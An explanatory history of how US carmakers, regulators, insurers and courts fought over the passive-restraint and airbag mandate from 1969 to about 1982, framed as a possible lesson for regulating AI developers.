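# How carmakers resisted the airbag mandate, and what that suggests about AI developers

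## Airbags, seat belts and the law that let Washington set car safety standards

An airbag is a cushion, folded into a car's steering wheel or dashboard, that fills with gas in a crash and catches the person behind it. Federal law requires airbags in every new American car, but the requirement did not cover all new cars and light trucks until almost thirty years after the government's first notice on the subject, in 1969. For most of that time, carmakers, regulators, insurers, presidents and courts fought over whether a car must protect people who do not fasten their seat belts. The dispute was over Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 (Standard 208), which covers the protection of occupants in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had a slightly different name until 1970, wrote and rewrote the standard.

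Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005), a main source for these events, comes from the pro-airbag side. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the car insurers' research institute and a leading proponent of airbags, supported the study that became the book. Albaum sat on the institute's board for eighteen years and was an officer of an insurance company that backed airbag requirements. Albaum says the book does not pretend to be neutral, but adds that IIHS never tried to guide its positions. The book's account of who filed what and when rests on public hearings and dockets that anyone can check, but its judgments of the carmakers' motives call for more caution.

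### What happens in a frontal crash

When a car hits a concrete wall at 30 miles per hour, the front bumper stops at once. The passenger compartment stops more gradually because the front of the car crumples, and the whole crash lasts about a tenth of a second. An unbelted person inside keeps moving at 30 miles per hour until they hit the steering wheel, windshield or dashboard. This impact, which safety researchers call the second collision, causes the injuries.

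A crash is easier on the body when it stops over a longer distance, because average deceleration equals the square of the speed divided by twice the stopping distance. According to *Seats and Occupant Protection Systems*, a chapter of a carmaker's manual, a belted person stops from 30 miles per hour in three to four feet, which works out to an average of 8 to 10 times the force of gravity. Someone who stops from the same speed against a dashboard, in three inches, undergoes about 120 times the force of gravity.

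A seat belt lengthens the stop by tying the body to the car, so the two slow down together. The webbing stretches, which adds a little more distance. It presses on the pelvis and chest, which bear force better than the face. But it presses on only a narrow strip of the body, and the head can still swing forward.

An airbag has to work much faster. A sensor detects the sudden slowing, and an igniter in the inflator starts a chemical reaction whose gas fills the bag. According to NHTSA, this all happens within a twentieth of a second. The person sinks into the bag, which then deflates. When Ford engineers looked at the idea in 1957, Albaum recounts, they did little more than identify the problem, which was to find a trigger and a gas supply that could work in the 40 milliseconds before the occupant hit the interior. The advantage of an airbag is its much larger area of contact with the body.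 In 1969 NHTSA estimated, from limited test data, that a 200-pound man would suffer minor to moderate injuries at about 40 times the force of gravity in a lap and shoulder belt, and at about 80 times behind an airbag.

Seat belts make up for several of the airbag's limits. A frontal airbag does little in a rollover or a rear-end crash, and once deflated it can't protect against a second impact. An unbelted person can slide underneath it, as a small female dummy did in one of General Motors' early tests, or be so close when it inflates that the bag itself injures or kills them. A belt holds the body back so that it meets the bag at the right distance.

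Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview published by IIHS, reports NHTSA's estimates for frontal crashes. A lap and shoulder belt alone, when worn, cuts the risk of death by 50 percent, more than the 34 percent for an airbag alone. Together they cut it by 61 percent.

The argument for airbags depends mostly on that proviso. Suppose that 14 in 100 people in the front seats buckle up, roughly the share of drivers who did in 1983. Belts then prevent about 7 percent of the frontal-crash deaths that would occur with no protection (0.14 × 50). Giving everyone an airbag as well raises the figure to about 38 percent (0.14 × 61 + 0.86 × 34). If everyone already wore a belt, adding airbags would raise it only from 50 to 61 percent. These figures are rough, because they apply later estimates to an earlier period and assume that people in serious crashes buckle up as often as everyone else, when in fact they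 do so less. But they explain how both sides could reason sensibly from similar facts. Ford told NHTSA in 1970 that belt use could rise to 60 percent and that this would do about as much good as airbags. Ford's comparison holds up well on these figures (30 percent against 34 for the airbag alone), though its forecast of belt use proved too high.

### How few people buckled up

By 1964 the major manufacturers had made front lap belts standard equipment. Five years later, a third of motorists told surveyors they wore them, but observers who looked into passing cars found that a fifth did.

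Belt use was also low in most later counts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a mid-1970s study in which observers at 138 sites found that 23 percent of drivers wore belts in 1972 cars with no reminder device, and 28 percent in 1973 cars with a warning light and buzzer. The share reached 59 percent in 1974 models, which had an ignition interlock that kept the car from starting until the front belts were fastened. The gain faded as owners disconnected the interlocks. *Seat Belt Usage Down* (Automotive Fleet, 1977) reported that a 1977 NHTSA survey of about 54,000 drivers in 11 cities put overall use at about 20 percent.

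The largest of these counts came at the end of the period. For *Restraint System Usage in the Traffic Population*, Perkins, Cynecki and Goryl (1984) used observations of 146,305 drivers in 19 cities between November 1982 and December 1983. Fourteen percent wore a belt. Seattle had the highest rate, at 25.6 percent, and Fargo and neighboring Moorhead had the lowest, at 5.6 percent. Drivers of imported cars wore belts twice as often as drivers of American ones. Perkins and colleagues saw no particular trend after 1978. The surveys cover different cities, and these 19 were not a national sample, so the figures can't establish an exact decline. But none of the roadside counts reached 30 percent when interlock cars were excluded.

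In a 1978 national survey that the Transportation Research Board cites, people who seldom wore seat belts found them confining, bothersome and uncomfortable, and many who never wore them thought they were dangerous. By two to one, the public preferred that the government require automatic protection in new cars over any policy that forced people to buckle up.

William Haddon, a public health physician and the first head of NHTSA, had reached the same preference by different reasoning. He often pointed out that pasteurized milk and chlorinated water protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. The equivalent in car safety is a passive, or automatic, restraint, which protects an occupant in a crash without the occupant doing anything. The two main kinds are the airbag and the automatic seat belt, which is cheaper and wraps around the occupant when the door closes or the car starts.

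The obvious alternative was a law making people wear the belts they already had. Douglas Toms, who ran NHTSA from the end of 1969, told carmakers in 1970 that neither Congress nor any state legislature would pass one, and no state did until 1984.

### What the 1966 Act allowed

NHTSA's power over car design was new. Road deaths had climbed from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. In 1965 a lawyer named Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's engineering. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, which made him famous, and the company's president apologized before a Senate subcommittee. The Senate then approved a car safety bill 76 to 0 and the House approved it 371 to 0, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress.

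The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 directed a cabinet secretary (from 1967 the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA) to set safety standards for new vehicles. Congress defined a standard as a minimum level of vehicle performance that is practicable, meets the need for safety and provides objective criteria. Carmakers later argued that Standard 208 was neither practicable nor objective.

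Once a standard took effect, the law barred companies from selling new cars that failed it. The fine was $1,000 per car, up to $400,000 for a related series of violations, which was small for a company like General Motors, with profits of $1.7 billion in 1964. A federal court could also halt sales of the offending model, a far more serious threat. Anyone a standard would harm, including carmakers, had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The same procedural law governed both issuing and revoking a standard, which mattered when the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 on the withdrawal of the passive restraint requirement.

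Congress also barred the states from keeping a standard that differed from the federal one for the same aspect of a car's performance. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law preemption. But another clause provided that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. Courts hearing airbag lawsuits would have to decide how far the two clauses limited each other.

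The Act gave NHTSA no power to require people to wear seat belts, because traffic law stayed with the states. It also gave the president no explicit right to review a standard, as Albaum notes, but President Nixon intervened in 1971 anyway.

### Setting a result or naming a device

Congress wanted performance standards, which set a result, such as a limit on the forces that reach a crash dummy, and leave the choice of device to the carmaker. The first version of Standard 208, in 1967, instead specified lap and shoulder belts and listed the seats that must have them. The passive restraint rules that followed were performance standards. A company had to run a car into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, with the dummies unbelted unless the belts fastened themselves, and keep the forces on the dummies below set limits. It could use an airbag, an automatic belt or padding, and Nissan was working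 on a net that dropped from above.

The industry had asked for performance standards as early as 1959. Such standards leave engineers free to choose a design and let firms compete to find the cheapest or best solution. But they need a test that gives the same result every time, and in 1970 NHTSA could say only that its dummies were the best available. They also let a company choose a device that just passes. Automatic belts, which many owners could unhook, thus came to satisfy a rule whose drafters had airbags in mind.

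The passive restraint requirement was also a technology-forcing rule, meaning it demanded more than existing products could do, so firms had to develop new technology. Nader had argued in 1965 that regulators should push technology forward this way. Albaum finds no clear encouragement of the idea in the Act's legislative history. The House committee took "practicable" to cover technical ability and economic factors. The Senate committee called safety the overriding consideration but also allowed for cost, feasibility and lead time. Neither formula settles what to do when a regulator thinks a device could be ready in three years and the manufacturer says it cannot. The regulator has to guess what engineers could achieve with more money and a deadline, and most of the engineers who know work for the companies that would have to pay for the development.

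### Who stood to gain or lose

General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, the Detroit three, faced the cost of new tooling, lawsuits if an airbag failed or went off by accident, and customers who might balk at the price. Many in the industry also believed that safety does not sell, because Chevrolet had outsold Ford in 1956, when Ford built its advertising around safety. But demand for Ford's optional seat belts had far exceeded the company's plans, and some Ford executives believed that sales would have been worse without the campaign. The three companies did not start with a common position on airbags. Ford was developing them with a supplier before any regulator took an interest, and General Motors' president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and saw "air cushions" as their replacement.

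Importers had a growing market share to protect. Their American sales nearly tripled in the late 1960s, while Detroit's stayed below their 1965 peak. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz said in 1969 that they could not meet the first proposed deadline, and the other foreign makers joined them in asking for more time. Some put their effort into belts. Volvo had fitted shoulder belts since 1959, and Volkswagen sold an automatic belt on its Rabbit from 1975.

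A mandate would guarantee airbag suppliers a market. Shares in Eaton, Yale and Towne, the leading airbag developer, reached a new high in August 1969 as the trade press predicted a requirement. But the company sold to carmakers, and by 1970 its spokesman was praising the proposed rule while asking for a slower timetable. Makers of ordinary seat belts, who could lose their business, argued that airbags should at most supplement belts.

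Insurers pay for injuries, and around 1970 they began to see federal safety rules as a way to slow the rise in premiums. Allstate was the first to take a public stand, in 1970. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave insurers technical credibility, especially because William Haddon became its president almost immediately after leaving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in 1969. Consumer advocates had the least money at stake. Ralph Nader and the Center for Auto Safety, which he founded with Consumers Union, pressed for the passive restraint rule and went to court when officials delayed it.

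### Timeline, 1969–1998

- **1969:** NHTSA gives notice that it may require airbags, or something as protective, by 1972.
- **1970:** NHTSA issues its first passive restraint rule, for front seats from July 1973.
- **1971:** Ford's leaders complain to President Nixon, and NHTSA moves to postpone the requirement to August 1975.
- **1974:** General Motors offers airbags on some large cars. Congress forbids NHTSA to require ignition interlocks.
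- **1977:** The Carter administration issues a new passive restraint rule.
- **1981:** The Reagan administration withdraws it.
- **1983:** The Supreme Court finds the withdrawal unlawful.
- **1984:** Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole orders automatic protection, to be phased in over the 1987 to 1990 models.
- **1991:** Congress requires airbags by name.
- **1998:** By September the requirement covers all new cars and light trucks.

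People compare this episode with AI because lawmakers are again considering safety rules for a few powerful companies whose engineers know far more than any regulator about what the product can be made to do. The airbag fight is over, so we can also check which of the companies' objections proved correct and what finally changed their behavior.

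## The first rule, the 1971 White House meeting and the ignition interlock, 1969–1974

### A deadline that kept moving

In July 1969, NHTSA issued an advance notice, the step before a formal proposal, titled "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems". The title named a device, although the law called for performance standards. John Volpe, President Nixon's Transportation Secretary, approved the notice. Volpe had doubted the technology until that spring, when, according to Albaum, NHTSA's staff arranged for him to see films of crash tests.

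Over the next five years the date for protecting people in the front seats kept changing:

| Step | Date for front seats | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969, advance notice | January 1, 1972 | NHTSA thought airbags were in their final stages of development |
| May 1970, proposal | January 1, 1973 | Every carmaker had asked for more time |
| November 1970, rule | July 1, 1973 | Companies needed time to build factories and finish development |
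| March 1971, revised rule | August 15, 1973 | The new date matched the yearly change of models |
| October 1971, proposal (final in February 1972) | August 15, 1975 | NHTSA cited severe financial hardship for carmakers, and allowed ignition interlocks in the meantime |
| December 1972, court ruling | None, until a reasonable time after NHTSA specified a better dummy | The crash test was not objective |
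| March 1974, proposal | Start of the 1977 model year | NHTSA had settled on a new dummy and was starting again |

In the 27 months between the first notice and the proposal of October 1971, the deadline receded by 43 months.

Some of the early delay had good technical reasons. At a public meeting in August 1969, General Motors described a test with a dummy the size of a six-year-old, resting against the dashboard. The airbag threw it back with lethal force. Ford's chief body engineer tried to set off an airbag outside the hall, but it did not go off. No company thought it could meet the dates NHTSA proposed in 1970. In comments filed that August, Renault offered front-seat protection by January 1974, and Volkswagen and the Japanese makers by January 1975. General Motors planned to have air cushions in every car and light truck by its 1975 models. Chrysler said it could comply by 1975, and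 American Motors by its 1976 models. Ford was willing to promise airbags only as an option, and not for the driver.

Judging by those statements, August 1975 was a reasonable deadline. But the companies backed away from their promises as the deadline moved later. Chrysler told NHTSA in April 1971 that it did not know when it could comply, and in June 1973 General Motors asked the agency to postpone the requirement indefinitely. A company gives up little by promising to meet a date five years away, so the promise is weak evidence of what it will do when the date gets close.

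### What Ford's leaders told Nixon

The longest postponement, from 1973 to 1975, began with a meeting in the Oval Office. On the morning of April 27, 1971, Nixon spent 35 minutes with Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, and Lee Iacocca, its president. Nearly two decades later, Iacocca won a safety award for putting airbags in Chryslers, as Nader notes in *Airbags and Nixon*. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, sat in, and a hidden recorder taped the conversation. According to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*, archivists later transcribed the tape on the orders of a court hearing a lawsuit against General Motors. The transcript, which appears in Frontline's *rollover*, the website of a television documentary, has many gaps where the archivists could not make out the words.

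Nixon began by calling his own views "extremely pro-business" and said that the administration was in many cases fighting "a delaying action" against environmentalists and consumer advocates. Henry Ford then set emissions aside as too political and said that safety rules worried the company most. He wanted the Department of Transportation to weigh what its rules cost against what they achieved. Iacocca wanted more time, such as three years to convert Ford's cars a third at a time. The company had until the following Monday to challenge the passive restraint rule in court. When Ehrlichman said that the department could simply suspend its order, Iacocca replied that Ford's lawyers had already checked and agreed.

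Most of the conversation was about money. Henry Ford said that government requirements would add between $100 and $800 to the price of a car by 1975, before inflation. The Pinto, the company's cheapest model, sold for $1,919, and he expected that price to rise by about 50 percent in three years, mainly because of safety rules. Iacocca said that Ford's cars already carried $150 worth of safety equipment and that the rules up to and including airbags would add another $250, five times the figure that Douglas Toms, the head of NHTSA, was giving in speeches.

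Ford's own advertising suggests the airbag was a small part of this problem. In June 1971 the company told newspaper readers that airbags would cost $100 for the front seats and about the same for the rear. NHTSA, relying on suppliers, put the cost at half that. Even at Ford's price, front airbags would be only about a tenth of the $960 increase that Henry Ford predicted for the Pinto.

The other argument was about imports. Iacocca said foreign cars had 15 percent of the American market and about 27 percent on the West Coast. Henry Ford conceded that foreign makers would have to meet the same rules, so the argument depended on wages. Iacocca said the Japanese would pay $1.50 an hour to install the new equipment, while Ford would pay $7. That is a real disadvantage if the equipment takes a lot of labor to make. But the importers evidently did not expect to gain from the rule, since they too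 had asked for more time and their trade association soon joined the lawsuit against it.

Iacocca also called shoulder belts and headrests "complete wastes of money". This remark fits poorly with Ford's public position that belts, when worn, could substitute for airbags.

### What the department did next

Nixon told his visitors that he would not judge the airbag until he had heard the other side. Three days later he had decided, at least for the time being, that he wanted the order suspended. Ehrlichman told Transportation Secretary Volpe in a telephone call transcribed in Frontline's *Conversation with Sec. Volpe*, explaining that the companies had made a persuasive case and were "an industry which are basically our friends". Before agreeing to comply, Volpe predicted an avalanche of protest in the newspapers and said that Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, had told him the company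 could meet the rule if it had a choice of methods and until 1973.

Volpe kept arguing. Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) reproduces his handwritten letter of May 12. In it he promised to "repeal or drastically modify" the rule, but asked to present his case first and suggested that Nixon talk to Cole. Nixon saw James Roche, the chairman of Cole's company, who spoke against airbags. Nixon then told Volpe that the decision would stand.

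Over the summer the department and the carmakers bargained over what would replace the 1973 deadline. Volpe reported on August 31 that Ford and Chrysler wanted permission to use seat belts with ignition interlocks and expected the airbag requirement to disappear eventually. In September Peter Flanigan, a White House aide, told Nixon that the heads of all four American companies accepted the revised rule, which then had a deadline of the 1977 model year, and that some called it "very reasonable". Volpe, worried about the political reaction, got the deadline moved up to 1976 models. Flanigan reported that the executives he had consulted also found this acceptable but would say publicly that they wanted more time.

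NHTSA published the proposal on October 1, 1971. Ralph Nader and the Center for Auto Safety attacked it at once and sued for the White House correspondence, which a judge refused to release.

The Miller Center's *488–22*, a log of Nixon's tapes, lists campaign contributions and Henry Ford II among the subjects Nixon and Ehrlichman discussed on the afternoon of the meeting. Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon wanted an aide to ask the Ford people for a donation. Nader, in *Iacocca's GW Commencement Speech on Auto Safety*, puts Henry Ford's contributions at $49,766. None of this proves that contributions bought the postponement, and Nixon was on Ford's side before the visitors mentioned airbags.

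### The court and the crash dummy

The carmakers went to court even though the White House had helped them. Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and the importers asked the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, to strike down the March 1971 rule. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, Judge Peck (1972) agreed with the agency on nearly every legal question but still stopped the rule.

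The companies mainly argued that NHTSA could require only devices that were already developed and ready to install. Peck answered that Congress had told the agency to consider the industry's technological ability, which would be pointless if the agency could require only existing technology. A House committee had also rejected the carmakers' 1966 attempt to tie safety standards to their own pace of innovation. So the agency could force companies to spend more on safety technology than they would have chosen to, but it could not demand the impossible or set a standard so severe that it put a manufacturer out of business.

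The companies also said that airbags were not yet practicable, but the judges could counter this with statements from other companies. General Motors, which had not joined the suit, had announced in 1970 that it would have passive restraints in all its 1975 cars. Eaton, the leading airbag supplier, had said in July 1971 that it could equip cars of every size by the 1973 deadline if orders came immediately. None of the companies suing was developing an airbag system. General Motors' schedule proved less reliable than the court supposed. By February 1972, as Peck noted, the company had cut its plans to an experimental system in up to 1,000 of its 1973 cars.

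Peck found that neither belts nor airbags protected people better in every kind of crash, and he left the choice to NHTSA.

The rule failed because its test dummy was poorly specified. The 1966 Act required objective standards, and Peck read this to mean that a test must give identical results whenever its conditions are exactly duplicated. NHTSA had taken its dummy specification from a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible. This changed the forces on the head, and the chest and skull specifications left similar latitude. A company could therefore pass its own test and fail the government's, even though both dummies met the specification. The society's subcommittee had said that the document should serve only as a guide.

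NHTSA did not really dispute this, but promised not to penalize a company if differences between dummies explained a failure. Peck called that assurance "illusory", because the agency would decide what explained the failure. He wrote that the agency could make carmakers invent a safety device, but not the instrument for measuring it at the same time. Judge William Miller, who was outvoted two to one, disagreed on this point and thought the companies could develop precise measurements as they developed the technology.

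The court told NHTSA to write a better specification and to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time afterward. Miller's dissent might have supported an appeal to the Supreme Court, but the agency did not appeal. Nixon was replacing Volpe, and Toms was about to leave. In August 1973 NHTSA adopted a new dummy that General Motors had helped to develop. The carmakers' complaint was therefore correct and fixable within eight months. But the requirement no longer had an effective date, and NHTSA did not propose another until the following March.

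### From Ford's proposal to the 1974 cars

In the meantime carmakers had the ignition interlock. For the car to start, NHTSA's rule required people in the front to sit down before fastening their belts, so that nobody could defeat the system by leaving the belt buckled across an empty seat. Unfastening the belt on the road set off a light and a buzzer but did not stop the car.

Ford was the most persistent promoter of the ignition interlock, but the seat belt makers proposed it at a public meeting in June 1970, and Peugeot, Renault and the Japanese company Takata also raised it that year. Ford told NHTSA in August 1970 that it was developing an interlock and would test the market before offering it widely. In September the agency rejected the idea as inconvenient and possibly unsafe. Ford wrote again in December, according to Nader, and in 1971 advertised the system in magazines as "Buckle-Start".

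NHTSA therefore adopted the ignition interlock in 1971, a year after turning it down. No research existed on whether interlocks worked. Toms later explained that the device let the agency grant the carmakers a delay while doing something that seemed likely to raise seat belt use.

Other carmakers were unenthusiastic about the interlock. General Motors and Chrysler welcomed the delay but opposed the interlock, which they thought would be unreliable. Volvo saw no evidence that it would work better than a warning system. Ford itself challenged details of the rule. In a second opinion by Peck, the court kept the interlock option but threw out the accompanying injury limits because they depended on the rejected test dummy. When General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked NHTSA to drop the interlock before the 1974 models appeared, the agency refused and called their fears speculative.

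The interlock raised belt use, especially of shoulder belts, until owners disconnected it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that 44 percent of drivers in interlock cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, against 8 percent in cars that had only a buzzer and light. Ford's own researchers counted 63 percent among its customers. James Gregory, who succeeded Toms, believed the interlock saved lives.

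Drivers hated the interlock. By October 19, 1973, only weeks into the model year, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters, and it estimated that over 98 percent opposed the device. Cars wouldn't start when the mechanism failed, and a bag of groceries on the front seat could also keep them from starting. Bobit (1973), in *Ed Bobit*, a column for managers of company car fleets, predicted that much of the industry would soon be saying "Nader stinks," although Nader had opposed the rule that allowed the interlock.

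### Congress steps in

In August 1974 Representative Louis Wyman of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to bar NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or any seat belt warning other than a light. House members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about individual liberty. Starting with the 1977 models, the amendment would also have let carmakers satisfy any federal restraint standard with ordinary belts, which would have permanently ended the passive restraint requirement. The House passed it 339 to 49.

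Safety groups and insurers then concentrated on saving the passive restraint rule, and hardly anyone defended the interlock. Allstate ran newspaper ads about a doctor who believed airbags had saved him and his wife in a high-speed collision. The heads of General Motors and Ford campaigned to end the interlock requirement, along with other safety and pollution rules.

Congress's compromise, the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which President Gerald Ford signed on October 27, gave the Department of Transportation 120 days to end the interlock and continuous-buzzer requirements. NHTSA could still require passive restraints, but it had to hold public hearings on any rule that called for something other than belts and then submit the rule to Congress, which had 60 days to reject it. Later that year Congress withdrew the bonus payments it had offered to states that required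 seat belt use. The ban on requiring interlocks remains in federal law, in the U.S. Code section *Nonuse of safety belts*.

### Was the interlock a trap?

Mother Jones' *Ultimate Fix* (1977) argued that Ford carried out a plan to sell Washington the interlock in order to kill the airbag, and then to have Congress kill the interlock. The magazine called this one of the most brilliant "double fixes" in the history of lobbying.

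There is good evidence that Ford wanted the interlock in place of the airbag. The company said so to NHTSA and in its advertising, and according to Volpe's August memo, it took the same position privately. The evidence that Ford meant the interlock to fail is much weaker. For that claim, Mother Jones relied on unnamed congressional staff members, some of whom said that Ford had written Wyman's amendment. The article also gets checkable facts wrong. It places Chrysler's chief executive in the meeting with Nixon, but the transcript shows that it was Iacocca. It also says NHTSA issued the interlock rule in August 1973, but the agency had made the rule final 18 months earlier.

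Nader and Representative John Moss claimed more narrowly that Ford's visit to Nixon led the White House to order the adoption of the interlock. Neither executive mentions the interlock in the audible parts of the tape. Albaum finds no direct evidence of such an order and thinks the interlock came out of the summer's bargaining as a way to justify delay.

For the plot to be real, Ford would also have had to irritate the buyers of its own 1974 cars on purpose, and General Motors and Chrysler would have been unlikely to fight a device that secretly helped them. By 1974 dealers were saying that the interlock drove customers away, which is enough to explain why the companies campaigned against it that year. More likely, Ford sincerely preferred the interlock because it was cheaper than an airbag, and gave too little thought to how people would react to it, despite warnings. NHTSA had called the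 device inconvenient in 1970, and Ford itself was nervous about the public's reaction before the cars went on sale.

The interlock hurt the airbag's prospects anyway. It was much cheaper, at $100 a car compared with $210 for an airbag and lap belt, according to NHTSA's 1974 estimates. Once the agency accepted it as a temporary alternative, carmakers no longer had to prepare to put passive restraints in their 1974 and 1975 models. When the public rejected the interlock, the government got the blame for requiring it, and Congress took the opportunity to restrict the agency's power over airbags too, even though an airbag needs nothing from the driver. NHTSA cited the debate in Congress as a reason to put off a decision on its March 1974 proposal, and Albaum thinks the memory of the interlock hampered airbag regulation for another ten years.

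In a 1979 commencement speech, Iacocca, by then at Chrysler, listed the interlock among the "gimcrack devices" that regulators had come up with when they got carried away.

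## General Motors' optional airbags and the dispute over cost, 1974–1982

In 1974, buyers of some large General Motors cars could avoid the ignition interlock by ordering airbags, which met the same federal rule. The company offered the option, called the Air Cushion Restraint System, on several Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles in model years 1974 through 1976, at a price of $225 to $315.

No law required General Motors to offer airbags, so its program is the closest thing in the 1970s to a test of whether they would spread without a mandate, and they did not. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, reports that the company initially expected to sell 300,000 or more cars with airbags, tooled up to build more than 100,000, and sold a little over 10,000. The test was imperfect because General Motors planned the program when it expected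 the government to require passive restraints within a few years, and by the time the cars went on sale the requirement had no date.

### A program that shrank before it started

General Motors began with 1,000 Chevrolets from the 1973 model year, which had airbags but no seat belts. Allstate bought some of them for its own fleet and added belts.

NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) describes how the system worked. One sensor sat in the bumper and another in the passenger compartment, and the electronics distinguished slow crashes from fast ones. Padding below the instruments kept the driver from sliding under the airbag. The passenger side had two bags and a bottle of compressed argon. One chemical charge helped release the gas in a slow crash, and a second also fired in a fast crash to fill the bags more quickly.

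General Motors' president, Edward Cole, had planned 100,000 cars with airbags for 1974 and a million for 1975. In June 1973, Albaum recounts, Cole told the Transportation Secretary that both plans were on hold because NHTSA had not settled on a test dummy. In August, nine days after the agency adopted its new dummy, Cole revived the program but cut it to 50,000 cars for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975. He said mass production needed automated tools that would take at least 15 to 18 months to get. In October the company said it would not prepare for mass production until the rule was certain, and it wanted NHTSA to wait for results from cars on the road.

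By then General Motors had also begun to doubt how effective airbags were. Four of its engineers had reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent of those killed, airbags with lap belts 29 percent, and lap and shoulder belts 31 percent. An Allstate actuary told a Senate committee that nobody had shown such judgments to be reliable. He added that half of the crashes came from a General Motors insurance subsidiary whose files contained too many single-car crashes, which tend to be more severe. More seriously, the figures for belts assumed that everyone wore them. The study still led the company to put lap belts in its airbag cars, and gave it a reason to treat the option as an experiment.

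### Why so few people bought airbags

Airbags may have sold poorly because people did not want them, at least at that price. Dealers partly blamed the price, and General Motors later told Congress that it had charged substantially less than it spent on each system. The interlock should also have helped sales, since it gave 1974 buyers an unusual reason to ask for airbags.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone tried to sell the airbags. In 1976 the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed car buyers and General Motors dealers, and called the program "an odd episode in the annals of auto marketing". As Abeles summarizes the article, many dealers knew little about the airbag, rarely mentioned it and often talked customers out of it. Some people who wanted a car with airbags struggled to find one. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that a dealer needs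 cars on the lot, television advertising and a brochure to sell an option. General Motors answered that it had made a ten-minute film for showrooms and run a full-page advertisement in the 20 largest markets and in national news publications. It had no data on how many airbag cars its dealers kept in stock. One of the company's studies from the time found that many car buyers considered airbags desirable.

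General Motors also had little financial reason to promote airbags. It told senators in August 1973 that it had spent $35 million on development. Spread over 10,000 cars, that was $3,500 each, but over the million cars once planned for 1975 it was $35 each. Making airbags standard on all its cars would take about $200 million more for plants and tools. The company could earn that back only at very high volume, and without a rule it would have had to create the demand itself while its competitors spent nothing. Abeles puts much of the blame on regulators, who kept changing the requirement, and some on the company for giving up quickly.

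General Motors made the cuts of 1973 before it had offered the option to the public, so weak demand can't explain them. Ralph Nader testified to the Senate in February 1974 that opponents of the airbag inside the company, led by its chairman, Richard Gerstenberg, had gained ground on the airbag's supporters. We largely don't know what buyers would have done if dealers had been well informed and had cars to show them. But the price was already below cost, so the dealers were probably not the whole problem.

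### Forecasts from $112 to $828

General Motors said in 1977 that it could not make airbags for much less than the $315 it had charged for the option. John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive who was by then a consultant, said that the company's normal costing method would have given a price of about $100. The Department of Transportation was using the same figure in a demonstration agreement it had just reached with carmakers. Cole, by then retired and still in favor of airbags, called any estimate under $150 unrealistic. Cole had the stronger case, since DeLorean's own estimate in 1978 was $192 for a run of 100,000 Buicks.

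The widest disagreement came in 1979, when the companies were preparing for a new passive restraint rule. Abeles lists these forecasts under 1982, the model year that most of them concerned:

| Source of forecast | Cars with airbags per year | Price to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | 200,000 | $828 |
| General Motors | 400,000 | $581 |
| Ford | 787,000 | $575 |
| General Motors | 750,000 | $509 |
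| Ford | Nearly all its cars | $235 |
| General Motors | Nearly all its cars | $193 |
| NHTSA | Nearly all cars | $112 |

The forecasts are not strictly comparable, because Ford stated its two highest in the prices it expected for 1982, while General Motors stated its own in 1979 prices. Even so, each company's highest forecast was at least three times its lowest, so a politician could cite the manufacturer for either a high or a low figure.

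The bottom three rows come from *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. According to Abeles, the auditors traced their differences to equipment and overhead. NHTSA had priced a system that would just pass the test, while the companies included better sensors and diagnostic electronics. The companies also allowed for a larger dealer markup and for items such as insurance, service training and product liability. The auditors said all the figures were too uncertain to place great confidence in.

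### How much volume could explain

Ford and General Motors assumed low volumes because they meant to comply mainly by installing cheaper automatic seat belts, with airbags as an option on a minority of cars. Abeles points out that this reasoning was circular, since airbags would be expensive because few cars had them, and few cars would have them because they were expensive. In 1982 General Motors sold about 3.5 million cars in the United States and Ford about 1.35 million, so both could have installed enough airbags to reach the lower costs in the table if they had chosen to or been required to.

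Airbags were expensive in small numbers. In 1980 Ford decided to limit them to its Lincoln and Mark VI models and asked suppliers for prices on 11,000 a year. The quote for the passenger unit was about $500, compared with $179 in Ford's earlier estimate for a higher volume. The government also faced high prices when it ordered about 5,000 Fords with airbags for its own fleet. Early reports put the extra cost at $300 to $500 a car, but by 1984, GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* put it at $1,050.

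Abeles fitted a curve to show how cost falls as production grows:

Y = A·X^b

Here Y is the cost per system in 2002 dollars, X is the number of systems, A is the cost of the first system, and b sets how steeply the cost falls as X grows. For systems with both driver and passenger airbags, the lowest of the three fitted curves has A = 8,156 and b = −0.2089. X^b is about 0.1206 at 25,000 systems and 0.0483 at 2 million, which gives costs of about $980 and $390 per system. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^−0.2089, or about 0.865, a reduction of about 13 percent.

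The curve is fitted to few points, and Abeles offers it only as an illustration. Most of those points appear to be forecasts at assumed volumes, so the curve describes what people expected and is weak evidence of what happened. The average also depends heavily on which forecasts are used. Over the first 3.5 million systems, it is $443 on the lowest curve and $801 on the highest.

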